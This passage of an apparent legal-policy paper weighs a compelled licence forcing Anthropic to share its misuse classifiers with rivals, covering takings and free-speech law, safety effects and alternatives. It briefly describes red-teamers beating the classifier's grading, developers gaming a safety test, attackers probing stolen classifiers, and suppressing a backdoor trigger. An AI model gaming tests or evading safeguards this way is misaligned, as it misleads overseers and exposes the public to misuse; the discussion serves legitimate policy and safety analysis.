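The draft licence goes further than most of the pesticide scheme. When the EPA relied on Monsanto's data to approve another product, the competitor did not have to see the data, whereas a rival AI developer would need to receive and use the training examples. Anthropic also did not submit its examples to the government in return for a permit. A law that covered only safeguards developed after it passed, and warned developers about the licence, would therefore be easier to defend than one that also covered existing secrets.

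The required payment might also exceed the amount needed to preserve the incentive to invent. The Court measured Monsanto's loss by the fall in the market value of its data. In the example above, losing exclusivity costs the maker 5, so full payment would require a royalty of 1.25 from each of four rivals, not 0.5. At 1.25, the maker loses nothing by licensing voluntarily. If courts treated the licence as a taking, the constitution could therefore rule out most of the royalties at which compulsion makes a difference, unless the government made up the shortfall.

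Congress may have more freedom with patents. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that in 2006 the Federal Circuit rejected constitutional claims over the government's use of patents, and that in 2018 the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises". Scholars still disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment protects them. If a safeguard is partly patented and partly secret, the secret training examples would be harder to license lawfully than the patented part.

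Lower courts have not settled how strongly the constitution protects secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredients public and provided no way to pay the companies. One judge thought publishing a secret destroyed all its value, which is automatically a taking, while another reached the same result by weighing the companies' losses and expectations. A confidential licence with arbitration would partly avoid both problems, since the secret would keep some of its value and the owner would be paid.

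The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) was more favourable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to report information about large price increases, and the state can publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The court rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be a taking. PhRMA (2026), the industry group that brought the case, asked the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that the ruling prevented companies from ever bringing such claims.

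AI companies have begun to make similar arguments. A California law requires them to publish a general summary of the data used to train their models, and xAI sued to block it. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a federal judge ruled in March 2026 that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but that xAI had described its own too generally to succeed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges at a November hearing on the company's appeal also seemed sceptical. The draft licence would be more vulnerable to such a challenge than California's law, because Anthropic could identify exactly which files it had to hand over.

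Legislators can influence what companies expect. In 2025 four states considered bills that would make developers publish their safety plans but let them remove trade secrets. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) warned that an unconditional exemption could lead companies to expect permanent secrecy and make later disclosure laws harder to defend. He proposed an exception for information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and a procedure for officials to challenge claims of secrecy. Such an exception would weaken the argument that developers had been promised they would never face a compelled licence, though it would not itself create one.

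### Free-speech objections

A developer could also argue that an order to explain its methods violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's required reports as commercial speech, which the constitution protects less strongly. The law passed the court's test because it served an important public purpose without going much further than necessary. Judge Bea, dissenting in part, did not regard an explanation of a company's pricing strategy as commercial speech, so he applied a much stricter test and concluded that the requirement to provide one failed it.

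The case is an imperfect guide to the draft licence because Oregon wanted economic facts about drugs already on sale, whereas the licence would require a company to teach a competitor its methods. Hattingh thinks laws can avoid most free-speech problems if they require only factual commercial information reasonably related to safety. The training examples and test results might meet that description. An order to lend engineers for 20 days would be harder to defend, since the engineers would have to explain and advise.

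Courts might also treat different parts of an AI system differently. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, though it considers laws that restrict the release of AI, not ones that force disclosure. If the distinction also applied to forced disclosure, the free-speech objection would be weakest for weights, which the draft leaves out because transferring them would give rivals one of Anthropic's commercial models.

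### Whether the licence would make people safer

The best safety argument for a licence is that attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If four of five equally capable models refuse to help make a weapon, an attacker can use the fifth, so an excellent safeguard at one company may protect the public very little. A licence could also reduce duplicated work. If five companies each spend 10 units of money developing the same safeguard, they spend 50 in total, where one project and four transfers might have cost little more than 10. The money and researchers saved could go towards other dangers.

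But the first argument also implies that a licence alone may not be enough. If three of four rivals adopt the safeguard, an attacker can still use the fourth's model. Adoption should be more likely now that the safeguard costs less to run, since the 2025 classifiers required a large amount of extra computing and the 2026 system needs much less. The 2026 system also refused only about 1 in every 2,000 queries. A rival may still decide that customers will not reward it for the expense.

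The technique may also not suit a rival's model. The rival can retrain the probe, but a separate classifier offers little protection for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run the model on their own computers without the classifier. Developers of such models would need a different safeguard.

A shared safeguard can also create new dangers. Attackers who obtained a classifier could search for inputs it misses without alerting the company. If several companies had trained their classifiers on the same examples, the same attack might work against all of them. Developing separate systems costs more but makes a shared weakness less likely.

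The safeguard could also increase risk by helping a company release a more capable model. Sharma and colleagues say they want to enable wide use of models with advanced scientific abilities. A rival that had held back such a model might release it after obtaining the classifiers. That would be good if the classifiers worked as well for the rival as for Anthropic, but dangerous if the rival installed them badly.

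### Alternatives to a compelled licence

A government could instead require models to pass a safety test and let developers choose their methods. Musser recommends considering numerical performance standards, partly because they don't have to force companies to reveal secrets. A standard would also cover companies that would never apply for a licence. OpenAI could meet it with its own system, and Anthropic could keep its training examples.

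The test would need careful design. In the most successful reports on Anthropic's early version, testers mainly exploited the marking scheme instead of breaking through the classifiers. They reworded dangerous questions until they were nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected phrases. A company could also exploit a poor test to pass, by tuning its safeguard to the questions it expected. The government could still keep compelled licensing as a reserve power in case only one company knew how to pass, but the dispute over table saws suggests it would need to settle the royalty before the deadline.

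The state could also buy the technique. In the invented example, the maker should accept any payment above 5, the value of its exclusivity, and rivals could then use the safeguard for free. A voluntary sale would avoid most constitutional objections and could include help from the maker's engineers. The US government bought nuclear patents in the 1950s on a similar principle. But the maker might hold out for much more than 5 if it knew how highly the government valued public safety, and officials might pay for a method that became obsolete within a year. Buying a safeguard would not oblige anyone to install it either.

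If public grants required recipients to share their results, as some American laws already do for other safety research, the public would not have to pay a company to give up exclusivity it already has. But outside researchers lack some of what Anthropic used to develop its classifiers. They cannot read a commercial model's internal activations, which a probe needs, or measure wrongful refusals on its live traffic.

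Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a partial solution that would require any developer releasing a leading AI model to publish a small "analog" model within three months. The analog would be trained on the same data and have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. Researchers could use it to develop and test safety methods, then transfer them to the larger model. *Position* estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a leading model.

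The proposal depends on whether methods transfer from the analog to the leading model. In an experiment led by one of its authors, researchers suppressed a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they adapted the method to a model six times as large, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. Another group transferred similar adjustments to a model eight times as large. But under the proposed size limits, the leading model could be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog, far beyond the range of these tests.

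Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, argue that an analog would let developers keep their most valuable methods secret. Publishing the analog's weights could still reveal commercially useful information, so a developer might raise some of the same constitutional objections. Publishing them could also help attackers, because if safety methods transfer from the analog to the larger model, attacks may too. The proposed security review before each release might catch some of these weaknesses. An analog would not give rivals Anthropic's existing classifiers or training examples, but it would let far more researchers work on alternatives.
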